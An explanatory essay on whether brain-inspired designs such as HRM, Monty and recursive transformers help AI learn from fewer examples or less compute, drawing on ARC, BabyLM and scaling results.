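*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guan Wang and colleagues, describes one of the most widely discussed brain-inspired designs of recent years. The network (HRM) has 27 million parameters and learned Sudoku, maze and ARC puzzles from about 1,000 examples each. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. HRM has two small modules, one slow and one fast, which the paper presents as a copy of the brain's hierarchy and its multiple timescales.

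HRM's reported score on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the ARC test, was 41 per cent. ARC Prize, which runs the test, checked this score in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). HRM scored 32 per cent on puzzles its developers had never seen and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to the summary in *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*. The 32 per cent score is impressive for such a small network.

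ARC Prize then ran control experiments. *ARC-AGI and Small Models* reports that replacing the two-speed hierarchy with an ordinary transformer of similar size changed performance by only about five percentage points. Much more of the performance came from an outer loop that the original paper had hardly discussed. In this loop, the network takes its own answer as input and revises it several times to improve it. During training, it receives a correction after every attempt.

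This loop is a form of recurrence, which brains also have, so the useful ingredient could be recurrence rather than the hierarchy in the model's name. But the loop mattered most during training. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) tested a later network of the same kind and found that it had reached most of its final accuracy by the first step of recursion. The repeated corrections may therefore help more than the repeated computation, and they are part of the training method rather than the architecture.

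The figure of 1,000 examples also leaves out altered copies. The developers created up to 1,000 copies of each ARC puzzle, for instance by swapping colours or rotating the grids, which turns 1,000 puzzles into as many as a million. ARC Prize found that 300 copies were enough, but that is still up to 300,000 training puzzles. Making copies is easy and needs no new data, so it is fair to say that HRM learns from few original puzzles, but it trains on many variations of each one.

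The network also doesn't learn a general skill that it can apply to any new puzzle, whereas a person who has learned how ARC puzzles work can attempt an unfamiliar one straight away. Its training included the worked examples from the test puzzles, and ARC Prize found that training on other puzzles helped only a little. The network also receives an identity code for each puzzle as an input. When *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* replaced the correct code with a blank or random one in the later network, accuracy fell to zero.

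The Sudoku results are similarly narrow. In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026), an HRM trained on 9 × 9 puzzles solved 63.5 per cent of new ones, but none of the much easier 4 × 4 puzzles. The paper's own network has only 2 million parameters and is built to treat the symbols in a Sudoku as interchangeable, an inductive bias that comes from the rules of the puzzle rather than from neuroscience.

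### A smaller network without the hierarchy

The two-speed hierarchy does not seem to be the source of HRM's efficiency. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network that repeatedly improves its own answer. This Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as HRM, and scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, both higher than HRM's scores.

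Some of the score comes from the test procedure. The network answers many altered versions of each puzzle, and a vote among 1,000 answers decides what it submits. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* found that voting added 10.75 percentage points over a single answer. The network beat several much larger language models of the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those were general systems that had not trained on each test puzzle's examples as this network had.

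HRM's successor is good evidence that a small network can learn hard puzzles from little original data. Jolicoeur-Martineau removed the part of HRM that had supposedly come from the brain, and data efficiency improved.

### Monty and the cortical column

The Thousand Brains Project's system, Monty, departs more radically from conventional deep networks. It is based on the theory that the cortex consists of many similar columns, each of which learns whole objects by combining what it senses with where it senses it. Monty imitates these columns with modules that move a small sensor over an object and map the position of each feature in three-dimensional space. The modules learn by adding to these maps, without backpropagation. Several modules can vote on what the object is.

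*Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) tested Monty, a system with column-like modules, on identifying 77 simulated household objects and their orientations. It reported that Monty learned from few views and with far fewer arithmetic operations than a vision transformer. The task was narrow, however, because the set was small and the objects were rigid, whereas members of a single ImageNet category can look very different from one another. Besides its modules, Monty also differs from a transformer in its sensor, its learning rule and its way of storing shape. Comparing Monty with an ordinary program that stored the same three-dimensional maps in one place would show whether dividing the work among columns reduces the views or arithmetic operations needed for learning.

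## Does learning from fewer examples use less compute?

Monty reportedly saved both views and arithmetic, but many designs save one by spending more of the other. Training compute is roughly the product of three numbers:

compute = distinct examples × passes through them × operations per showing

In the rule C ≈ 6ND for training compute, D combines the number of examples with the number of passes over them, and 6N approximates the operations per token. A sample-efficient design saves compute only if increases in passes and operations don't cancel the reduction in examples.

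Recurrence increases the arithmetic a network does each time it processes an example. A network that runs the same block of layers four times on each input does about four times the arithmetic of one that runs it once, so it saves compute only if it needs less than a quarter as many examples. Repeating a small dataset also adds compute, because the network processes each example more times. The invented figures below count one run of the block as one operation.

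| Network | Distinct examples | Passes | Operations per showing | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block runs once | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 | 10 million |
| Block runs four times | 500,000 | 10 | 4 | 20 million |
| Block runs four times | 200,000 | 10 | 4 | 8 million |
| Block runs once, small dataset | 100,000 | 200 | 1 | 20 million |

The answer also depends on which network is used for comparison. An ordinary network with four different blocks does as much arithmetic per example as a network that runs one block four times, so if the second network needs fewer examples, it also needs less compute. Chen and colleagues made this comparison with plenty of text, and the network that reused its weights needed 6 to 8 per cent more compute.

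### The BabyLM Challenge

Language is a good area in which to study this trade-off, because the BabyLM Challenge has limited the number of words in its training datasets since 2023. Its main tracks allow 100 million or 10 million words, and the smaller figure is about what a child hears in the first two to five years. Much of the text the organisers provide is transcribed conversation, film subtitles and children's books.

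One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A network gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Another set of tests, GLUE, measures language understanding after extra training on each task.

The first winner was ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel. After training on 100 million words, it scored 85 per cent on BLiMP, compared with 84 per cent for Llama 2, a Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens. But Warstadt and colleagues report that ELC-BERT went through its text more than 450 times, or about 45 billion words in total. In the 10-million-word track it made over 2,000 passes. ELC-BERT therefore processed about as many training samples as BERT, whose text was more than 30 times larger. Training it still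 took far less compute than training Llama 2, a much bigger network, but it saved little compute compared with BERT.

Most of ELC-BERT's success came from its starting point, LTG-BERT, a transformer adapted for small datasets. LTG-BERT adds steps that keep the network's activity in a stable range, uses gated units, handles a word's content and position separately in attention, and scales the initial weights. ELC-BERT also lets each layer use a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers. That addition made little difference in a comparison in *Not all layers are equally as important* (2023), where LTG-BERT scored 85.8 per cent on BLiMP and ELC-BERT scored 85.3.

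Some other methods also worked in the first contest:

- Several teams trained on single sentences or short passages instead of long stretches of text. This can save compute too, because attention compares every token with the others in the same input.
- Some trained a "student" network to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" network. The rules required the teacher to learn from the contest's text as well, so this method used no extra words, but training or running the teacher takes extra compute.
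- One team built new training samples by joining passages from different contexts. It did this 40 times, which turned 100 million words into as many samples as a 4-billion-word collection would provide. The result was better than 40 passes through the same samples.

### What won once the organisers limited repetition?

Since 2025 the organisers have also capped the total number of words a network reads, counting repeats, at 100 million in the 10-million-word track and a billion in the others. This usually allows ten passes through the training text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times, and that unlimited passes favour teams with more computers.

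The 2025 contest gave separate prizes for task scores and for human-likeness. The human-likeness tests included whether people read more slowly the words to which a network gave low probability, and whether the network learned words in the same order as children. Another track let networks learn from a larger language model's feedback.

| Track and prize | Winner | Main idea | Winner's score | Best baseline |
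|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words, tasks | Simple-Diffusion | Recover hidden words, with the share of hidden words varying | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 100 million words, human-likeness | CLASS-IT | Extra training on following instructions | 20.4 | 26.5 |
| 10 million words, tasks | AMLM-Hard-Decay | Hide the words that the network finds difficult | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| 10 million words, human-likeness | MoEP | Divide the work among specialised modules | 31.5 | 19.8 |
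| Feedback, tasks | BLM | Learn from another model's scores for its stories | 54.4 | 54.1 |

GPT-2, an older OpenAI design, was the best baseline for human-likeness in the 10-million-word track. The other best baselines in the text tracks were versions of GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. The organisers retrained GPT-BERT for only ten passes through the training data, and none of the 100-million-word winners beat it. AMLM-Hard-Decay had the best task score among the 10-million-word entries but scored only 8.4 for human-likeness, less than any of the text baselines, which shows that a network can learn a lot from few words without learning it as people do.

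None of these winners copied a neural circuit. Hiding words, diffusion and specialised modules all came from machine learning. BLM has the clearest link to child development, since children also learn from other people's reactions. However, it beat the baseline by only 0.3 points, and its teacher was a Llama model trained on far more words than any child hears. The word limit includes the teacher's output but not its training data.

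Ideas from child development have done poorly overall in the contest. The most popular was curriculum learning, which starts with simple material and moves to harder text. In the first contest, 13 of 31 teams tried it, mostly without consistent improvement. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) again reported no benefit from curricula, and none from building in linguistic knowledge. An entrant writing in The Transmitter is more hopeful and suggests that some inspiration from human language acquisition can improve learning.

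Ideas from neuroscience have been tested less often than ideas from child development. *URCHIN* (2026) describes one such test, a language model whose units communicate in spikes, roughly as neurons do. The model was entered in all three tracks of the 2026 contest. Only its units are brain-like, since it learns by ordinary backpropagation.

### Do entries with more compute score higher?

In 2024, entrants could repeat their text without limit, and those that used more training FLOPs tended to score higher. In 2025, when repetition was limited, Charpentier and colleagues found a positive relationship between FLOPs and score only in the feedback track, and no strong relationship in either text track.

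The simplest explanation is that much of the earlier advantage came from extra passes, which the new rule removed. The evidence is limited because the two text tracks had only 22 models in total, and the models' designs differed in many ways. It does suggest that some training methods help models learn more from the same words without a matching increase in compute.

BabyLM still does not cap FLOPs themselves. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain that FLOPs are harder to count than words and that counting them might discourage entrants. They also say that, by some estimates, the entries probably use no more computation than a child has available. Without a cap, a team can still win by using a lot of computation on each word, and recurrence is a direct way to do that.

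### Reusing layers under a word limit

In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (August 2026), Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser measured the benefits and drawbacks of such a design. They first trained ordinary transformers of many sizes on only 10 million words. As the networks got larger, they kept fitting the training text better but eventually did worse on some of the tests, a sign of overfitting. Adding parameters was therefore a poor use of spare compute.

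Their alternative, RecursiveGPT, passes each token through one shared block 16 or 24 times. Nearly all the weights are the same on every pass, though each pass has a few small settings of its own. The smaller version also compresses its table of token representations, because a full table for 32,768 tokens can take up most of a small network's parameters.

Each score below is an average over three tests: a test of knowledge about the properties of things, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, and BLiMP. Each time is for one Nvidia A100 graphics chip or, for runs on several chips, the sum of the times on each.

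| Words | Network | Passes through the text | Parameters | Score | Training FLOPs | Chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Standard | 10 | 29 million | 45.1 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 9 minutes |
| 10 million | Standard | 146 | 29 million | 41.5 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | Not given |
| 10 million | Recursive | 10 | 28 million | 45.8 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 21 minutes |
| 100 million | Standard | 10 | 1.22 billion | 63.5 | 8.0 × 10¹⁸ | 17.6 hours |
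| 100 million | Standard | 50 | 1.22 billion | 56.7 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | Not given |
| 100 million | Recursive | 10 | 404 million | 63.9 | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | 64.4 hours |

With 10 million words, recurrence added 0.7 points and took about 15 times as many FLOPs. The best standard network gained 18.4 points when the text grew from 10 million to 100 million words. If scores rise evenly with the logarithm of the number of words, 0.7 points is worth roughly 10 per cent more text, which a standard network could train on with about 10 per cent more compute. Where more text is available, then, adding it takes far less compute than adding recurrence for a similar gain.

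When no more text is available, recurrence looks better. Spending the same extra compute on more passes over the text lowered the standard network's score by 3.6 points with 10 million words and 6.8 points with 100 million. Gülbahar and colleagues say they wanted to turn extra compute into a better score when the text is fixed, not to improve compute efficiency. Chen and colleagues' result is consistent with this. Under a similar limit, enlarging the network took 2.2 times as much compute as adding passes through a block. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026), a 10-million-word entry in that year's contest, also uses more computation in place of more parameters.

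The improvement doesn't come from recurrence alone. When Gülbahar and colleagues removed the compressed word table in a single test run, the recursive network's score fell from 46.2 to 44.9, no better than a standard network. Scores peaked at 16 passes through the block and fell slightly with more.

The training objective can matter more than the recurrence. On five of the contest's tests, the recursive network trained on 10 million words averaged 52.1, while AMLM-Hard-Decay averaged 56.0. Most of the difference came from a test of remembering which objects are in which box, and Gülbahar and colleagues consider that test unreliable. With 100 million words, the large recursive network averaged 59.9 and a version of GPT-BERT averaged 58.2.

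At Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain would do as much computation in about 12 hours as the most compute-intensive run in the table. A child has little text but a great deal of computation, so it is at least plausible that the brain, too, learns from few words by doing a lot of computation on each one. If so, copying recurrence would make sense for someone short of data but not for someone short of compute.

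### Do these networks learn grammar as infants do?

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences children hear are consistent with many different grammars, so children must be born with constraints, or inductive biases, that rule most of them out. A general-purpose network that learned grammar from no more words than a child hears would be strong evidence against this claim.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, September 2026) reviewed whether any network has done so. GPT-BERT scored highest on BLiMP, at 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 per cent, and the majority answer of a group is right about 96 per cent of the time. By some estimates, children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million words.

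The gap was larger on the constructions that matter most to Chomsky's argument. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front, because the first belongs to the clause "that is barking". Networks trained on fewer than 100 million words did little better than chance on tests of forming questions, and increasing the text from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on a wider set of such constructions.

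The networks also had help that children lack. About 10 per cent of GPT-BERT's training text in 2024 was child-directed speech, and two-thirds of the text came from outside the BabyLM collection. Even networks limited to ten passes were trained on every sentence ten times, whereas a child hears it once. Wilcox (2025) and the other organisers of the first contest accept part of this criticism, concluding that networks can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-scale dataset, but not yet in a cognitively plausible way.

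Bazin and colleagues conclude that the networks have neither refuted nor confirmed Chomsky's argument. That seems right, because a text-only network lacks voices, faces and any situation for the words to describe. Its failure therefore can't show that it fails for lack of an innate grammar.

Bazin and colleagues also found that replacing child-directed speech with other text made no consistent difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. They take this as a sign that the networks learn differently from children. But researchers disagree about how much children need child-directed speech, which weakens the inference. Tsimane adults in Bolivia, for example, rarely speak directly to young children, who still learn the language.

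### Why do fewer operations not always save time?

FLOPs are an imperfect guide to the time and money that training takes. The small recursive network used 15 times as many FLOPs as the standard one but took only 2.3 times as long. A very small network leaves much of a graphics chip idle. The recursive design kept the chip busier, running about six times as many counted operations per second. The FLOP estimate also leaves out the layer that turns the network's output into word probabilities, which takes time in both designs. Larger networks make better use of the chip even without recursion, and at that size the recursive design used 5.6 times the FLOPs and took 3.7 times as long.

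Sparse wiring usually has the opposite problem. A neuron in the brain connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, and an artificial network with a tenth of the possible connections needs, in theory, a tenth of the multiplications. But a graphics chip gets its speed from multiplying whole blocks of numbers at once, and it can skip a block only if every weight in it is zero. Suppose a designer removes 90 per cent of the connections at random and the chip works in blocks of 16 by 16 weights. The chance that all 256 weights in a block are zero is 0.9²⁵⁶, or about one in 500 billion, so the chip can skip almost nothing. Even with 99 per cent of the connections removed, about 92 per cent of the blocks still contain at least one connection.

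A program can instead store a list of the surviving connections and process only those. It then has to look up each weight's position and fetch numbers from scattered places in memory, which can take longer than the multiplications it skips. Regular patterns are much easier to speed up. For instance, a program can group local connections into dense blocks, but it mostly can't do this with the irregular wiring of a fly's connectome.

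Two designs with equal arithmetic can also run at different speeds because they fetch different amounts of data from memory. In the image layer counted earlier, local patches need 118 million multiplications per image with or without shared weights. The chip fetches 9,408 weights and reuses them if the patches share weights, but it has to fetch 118 million if each patch has its own, as in the brain. Processing many images together spreads those fetches across the images but doesn't eliminate them. A synapse avoids the problem because it stores its strength where that strength is used.

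Training time also falls by much less than the number of weights trained. Critical training changed under 3 per cent of CORnet-S's weights but cut the time per pass through the images by only 30 per cent. Freezing a weight removes only two of the six operations per weight in C ≈ 6ND, the two that calculate its own correction. If the error still has to travel back through the network, freezing nearly all the weights therefore saves only about a third of the computation. Freezing the early layers completely would save more, because the error would not have to travel back as far, but in those experiments it also reduced the match to the brain.

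### Training cost and running cost

Supporters of brain-like designs often cite the brain's low energy use, which is mainly an argument about running a network rather than training it. By the same count of operations, using a transformer takes about two FLOPs per weight for each token, against six in training. Once a network has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training, running it has taken as many FLOPs as training it. A design that needs less compute to run can therefore be worth having even if it takes just as much to train.

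On chips built for spiking networks, a unit that stays silent uses very little energy. On an ordinary graphics chip, the program may still have to compute every unit at every time step, so most of that saving disappears. Low power consumption on either kind of chip doesn't show that the network learned from fewer examples or with fewer operations.

Recurrence increases the computation needed to run a network, since every token goes through the block many times. Some of those passes may be unnecessary. In the large recursive network, about half of the predictions had stopped changing by the 16th of 24 passes, so a version that stopped early on easy tokens could save computation in use. It would save less in training, where the chip processes many tokens together and usually has to wait for the one that needs the most passes.

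Low power doesn't guarantee low total energy use, either. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, and at that rate five years of childhood would take nearly 900 kilowatt-hours. An A100 chip draws at most about 400 watts, so the 64 chip-hours used to train the large recursive network took at most about 26 kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling and the rest of the computer. But the child's brain does far more in those five years than learn to tell good sentences from bad ones, and the child still learns grammar better than the network does.

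## If behaviour is already matched, is neuroscience still needed?

A sceptic can accept that children learn grammar from far fewer words than networks do and still see no reason to study the brain. Leading language models already write fluent English, whatever it cost to train them. The argument runs as follows:

1. What matters about a system is what it can do.
2. With enough training, general-purpose networks can do what people do, or do it better.
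3. Structure that designers build in by hand helps for a while, but general methods overtake it as computing power grows.
4. So neuroscience is unnecessary for building capable systems.

### Is speed of learning part of behaviour?

Premise 1 is right for many purposes. A doctor who uses a network to read X-rays cares how many diseases it misses, not whether its layers resemble the visual cortex. Similarly, the neurobiologist Mac Shine thinks networks now differ so much from brains that it makes more sense to treat them as another kind of information-processing object, interesting in its own right (Quanta Magazine, *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, 2025).

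Learning is also something a system does, although "what it can do" usually means what the finished system can do. A person who sees an unfamiliar tool once will probably recognise it from another side the next day, and anyone can score that without looking inside the person's head. A test of learning measures accuracy on a new task after one example, ten examples, a hundred and so on, while an ordinary test measures accuracy only after training has ended. Two learners can have the same score on the ordinary test but need very different numbers of examples to learn a new task. If learning counts as behaviour, a network that needs a thousand times as much experience as a person has not matched human behaviour, even if their final scores are identical.

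The sceptic can fairly reply that people don't start from nothing either, so the test should begin after pretraining, when a network already knows a lot. But the sceptic then concedes that the speed of learning matters, and must also consider what happens after training. The zoologist Matthew Cobb points out in Quanta Magazine that even one maggot differs from another, because each learns from its own surroundings. Most networks in use, by contrast, keep the weights they had when training ended. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, has proposed with colleagues that networks would learn continuously if they had an equivalent of neuromodulators, the slow-acting chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. This is still a theory, but the same group has some preliminary experimental evidence for a simpler idea, that networks learn better when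 their units fire at different rates.

The objection matters more in practice when examples are scarce. When they are plentiful, slow learning only makes training more expensive. But if a disease has 200 recorded cases, a network that needs 20,000 will never learn to diagnose it from those cases alone.

### Which human abilities have networks matched?

Premise 2 has become much easier to defend. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many methods in modern AI mostly harness one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, infers that the model behind it was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. Ramaswamy's 2025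 claim that networks have "no way to reason" like a human brain is hard to maintain after such a proof, unless reasoning must mean reasoning by the brain's own method.

But passing human performance is different from matching human behaviour, and beyond a certain point the two goals conflict. Suppose a person and a network each label 1,000 pictures and each get 900 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on about 810 pictures and both wrong on about 10, so chance alone makes them agree on 820. A common measure of how far their mistakes coincide is

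κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the person and the network agree on 910 pictures, κ = (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures. A better network that gets 990 right must be right on at least 90 of the pictures the person got wrong, so it can't reproduce the person's pattern of errors, however it works inside.

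The evidence that models match human errors is much weaker than the evidence that they match human ability. In Gokce and Schrimpf's scaling study, the fitted curve for behavioural alignment reached only 0.47 at 10²⁰ FLOPs, and halving the remaining mismatch would take about 100,000 times as much compute. None of the ImageNet-trained transformers that Rajesh and colleagues tested followed Weber's law.

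Results on unfamiliar tests are also mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on other measures but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such restrictions. If so, some recent progress reflects practice in particular settings. A person's skills might carry over to new settings more easily, but the benchmark does not test that directly.

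None of this weakens the position of a sceptic who only wants correct answers, since they would want a model to avoid human mistakes. But it matters to someone who wants to model human vision or predict where a human colleague will go wrong, because they need a model that makes the same errors as people, even if another model scores higher.

### What does the bitter lesson predict?

Premise 3 comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which makes built-in knowledge look like one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so far more of it becomes available soon after a typical project ends, and methods that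 can use it do better.

The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", but says it later plateaus and can even hold back progress. Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*, observing that many newer entrants to AI also preferred big learning networks to specialised structure.

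In the scaling law L = E + A/C^a, where L is loss and C is training compute, the short-term help from built-in structure is a lower A, and the plateau Sutton describes is a higher E. A lower A saves the same fraction of training at every target loss, so more compute does not by itself remove the benefit. A general design overtakes a structured one only if it has a lower floor (E) or a steeper curve (a larger exponent a), or if the built-in structure makes the structured design hard to enlarge. Convolutional networks trained on 4 billion images kept up with transformers, so Sutton's plateau has not appeared for convolution on ordinary photographs.

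A developer might still decide that a fixed saving isn't worth the trouble of finding it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models is growing fivefold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, better training techniques and data also make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. If compute grows by a factor g each year, a general network catches up with the present level of a design that saves a factor k after

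ln k / ln g years.

| Saving from built-in structure | Catch-up time with 5 times more compute a year | Catch-up time if methods also improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10-fold | 17 months | 10 months |
| 100-fold | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |

On these figures, a research programme that takes five years to find a tenfold saving looks like a poor investment, unless the saving also applies to every later network. But part of the fivefold growth comes from developers spending more, not from cheaper computation, so someone with a fixed budget would wait longer than the table suggests. The calculation also assumes that the extra compute is useful, but when Gülbahar and colleagues used more of it to repeat the same 10 million words, their standard network got worse.

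It is also unclear how far the history of computer chess and speech recognition applies to brain-derived priors. Sutton argues against building in "how we think we think", meaning researchers' ideas about their own reasoning, and recordings from a cat's visual cortex are a different kind of evidence. But he also warns against building in simple ideas about space, objects and symmetries. Local wiring builds in an idea about space, and convolution builds in a symmetry, because it treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. Sutton nevertheless names convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision networks have kept.

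### How much do convolution and attention owe to neuroscience?

Transformers also contain designed structure, including attention and weights shared across all tokens. Unlike a chess programmer's rules, this structure is general enough to work for text, photographs and video. A sceptic could therefore narrow premise 3 to cover only specialised structure. That would make the premise easier to defend, but it would no longer exclude a brain-derived prior that is just as general, such as recurrence.

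Of these two designs, only convolution has clear roots in neuroscience. Its local wiring follows Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex, although its shared weights came from engineering. Attention has little connection to neuroscience beyond the name, according to the sceptical essay in The Transmitter on the brain's "exclusive rights". In psychology, attention means the way expectations or deliberate choice adjust what a person processes. In a transformer, it only relates words to one another. It does this by multiplying one set of activities by another, whereas most steps in a network multiply activities by stored weights. Multiplying activities together would be awkward to do with neurons, according to the essay. Backpropagation, the standard way to train both designs, was not directly based in neuroscience either, according to Quanta Magazine.

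The same sceptical essay credits neuroscience with inspiring several other standard tools, including dropout, max pooling and reinforcement learning. Dropout switches off random units during training, which resembles the failure of synapses to transmit. Max pooling keeps only the strongest response in a neighbourhood, which resembles the way neurons inhibit their neighbours. However, a resemblance does not prove that an inventor was thinking of the brain.

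In a citation analysis in The Transmitter, Renato Duarte finds that the connection between AI and neuroscience is real and growing but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. A commentary listed on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page argues that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence. That seems plausible for old ideas, since an engineer who adds a convolutional layer today doesn't need to cite a 1962 paper on the cat's visual cortex. The argument gives less support to the claim that recent findings are having an effect.

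### Why do better models grow more brain-like?

Although neuroscience contributed little to transformers, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that transformers represent the world in ways that resemble the brain's. Their paper, *Alignment between Brains and AI*, was later presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. It compared 594 vision models and 36 language models of up to 72 billion parameters with functional MRI scans of four people looking at thousands of photographs.

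The researchers gave the vision models the photographs and the language models written captions of them. Much as in the V1 studies, they compared which inputs produced similar activity in each layer of a model and in each brain region. They then asked whether models that scored higher on standard tests were also more brain-like.

Models that performed better on tests also tended to be more closely aligned with the brain, although nobody had trained them to be. The correlation between test performance and brain alignment was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. In a straight-line fit, performance therefore accounts for about 79 per cent of the variation in alignment for language and 28 per cent for vision. At equal accuracy, vision transformers were slightly more brain-like than convolutional networks, even though convolutional networks take more of their structure from the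 visual cortex.

When the researchers grouped the models by which brain regions they matched, models with similar architectures mostly ended up together. Architecture therefore seems to influence which regions a network matches, even if it doesn't determine how closely the network resembles a brain.

They also followed some models through training. One family of vision models reached about 85 per cent of its final brain alignment after a fifth of its training, while its accuracy rose more gradually. In a family of language models, alignment levelled off about a tenth of the way through training, before scores on two language tests had reached half their maximum. The preprint suggests that models may need to develop brain-like representations before they can reach high performance.

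The conference version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* is more careful. It adds Granger tests, which check whether the past values of one quantity improve predictions of another beyond what the second quantity's own past can do. Past alignment predicted later performance more reliably than past performance predicted later alignment. The paper now calls brain-like representations a "robust early-emerging correlate of learning". The more cautious wording is justified, because a network might learn general features of images early, and those features might produce both the alignment and, after more training, the higher score. The conference version also explains that the language result concerns the meaning of pictures, since the people in the scanner were looking at images, not reading.

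A sceptic can say the study shows that ordinary training can make a network brain-like, with no neuroscience in the design. A supporter can answer that if so many good networks end up near the brain's solution, a designer could reduce training by starting closer to it. The study didn't test this, because it didn't count how many examples brain-like and other networks needed to reach the same score. Two earlier results suggest that reducing training this way won't be simple. The untrained CORnet-S matched the brain half as well as the trained version but had almost none of its accuracy. And when Gokce and colleagues trained a transformer partly on brain recordings, its alignment with the brain rose slightly but its ImageNet accuracy fell.

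### Where did recent efficiency gains come from?

We can also judge neuroscience's usefulness by looking at what has recently reduced the compute needed to train leading systems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast training methods improve. They imply that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every six to eight months, a three- to fourfold improvement each year.

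Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much of the progress came from better data and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a language model and a public collection of training text. They trained different combinations, such as a 2019 model on 2025 text, and compared scores on ten fairly easy tests. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better data had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models by a factor of 3.7.

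The 2019 training data had about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, developers were drawing on scrapes of the whole internet and training classifiers to pick out the text that would most improve a model. Changes to the models included new optimisers, activation functions, initial weights and ways to mark word positions. These refinements came from within machine learning and don't obviously draw on recent neuroscience.

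The 3.7 figure doesn't include everything architecture has contributed. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their figure excludes the earlier switch from LSTMs. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, that switch alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 to 29, and it led away from brain-like recurrence. Patel and Han also trained small models, and they think many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible. If the two factors multiply, the gains they found come to about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year, well below the other estimates.

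Scale may explain part of the difference. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes innovations that help little or even do harm at small scale but become more useful as compute grows. Its invented example is a network divided into specialised modules, which reduces the compute needed 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOPs but fourfold at 10²⁵. Brain-derived priors in vision have mostly done the opposite, giving a large advantage at first that shrinks later. That pattern is less useful to a company that trains at the largest scale.

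The newest gains are harder to explain. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well 13 of its base models predict unseen code from its codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the record for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

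A curve like this shows when prediction improved but not what improved it. gw suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to enlarge its pretraining runs, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research together with much more compute. This explanation needs no new principle from the brain, but gw offers it only as the default hypothesis. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also reports researcher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. The post considers this unlikely but possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test data are limited.

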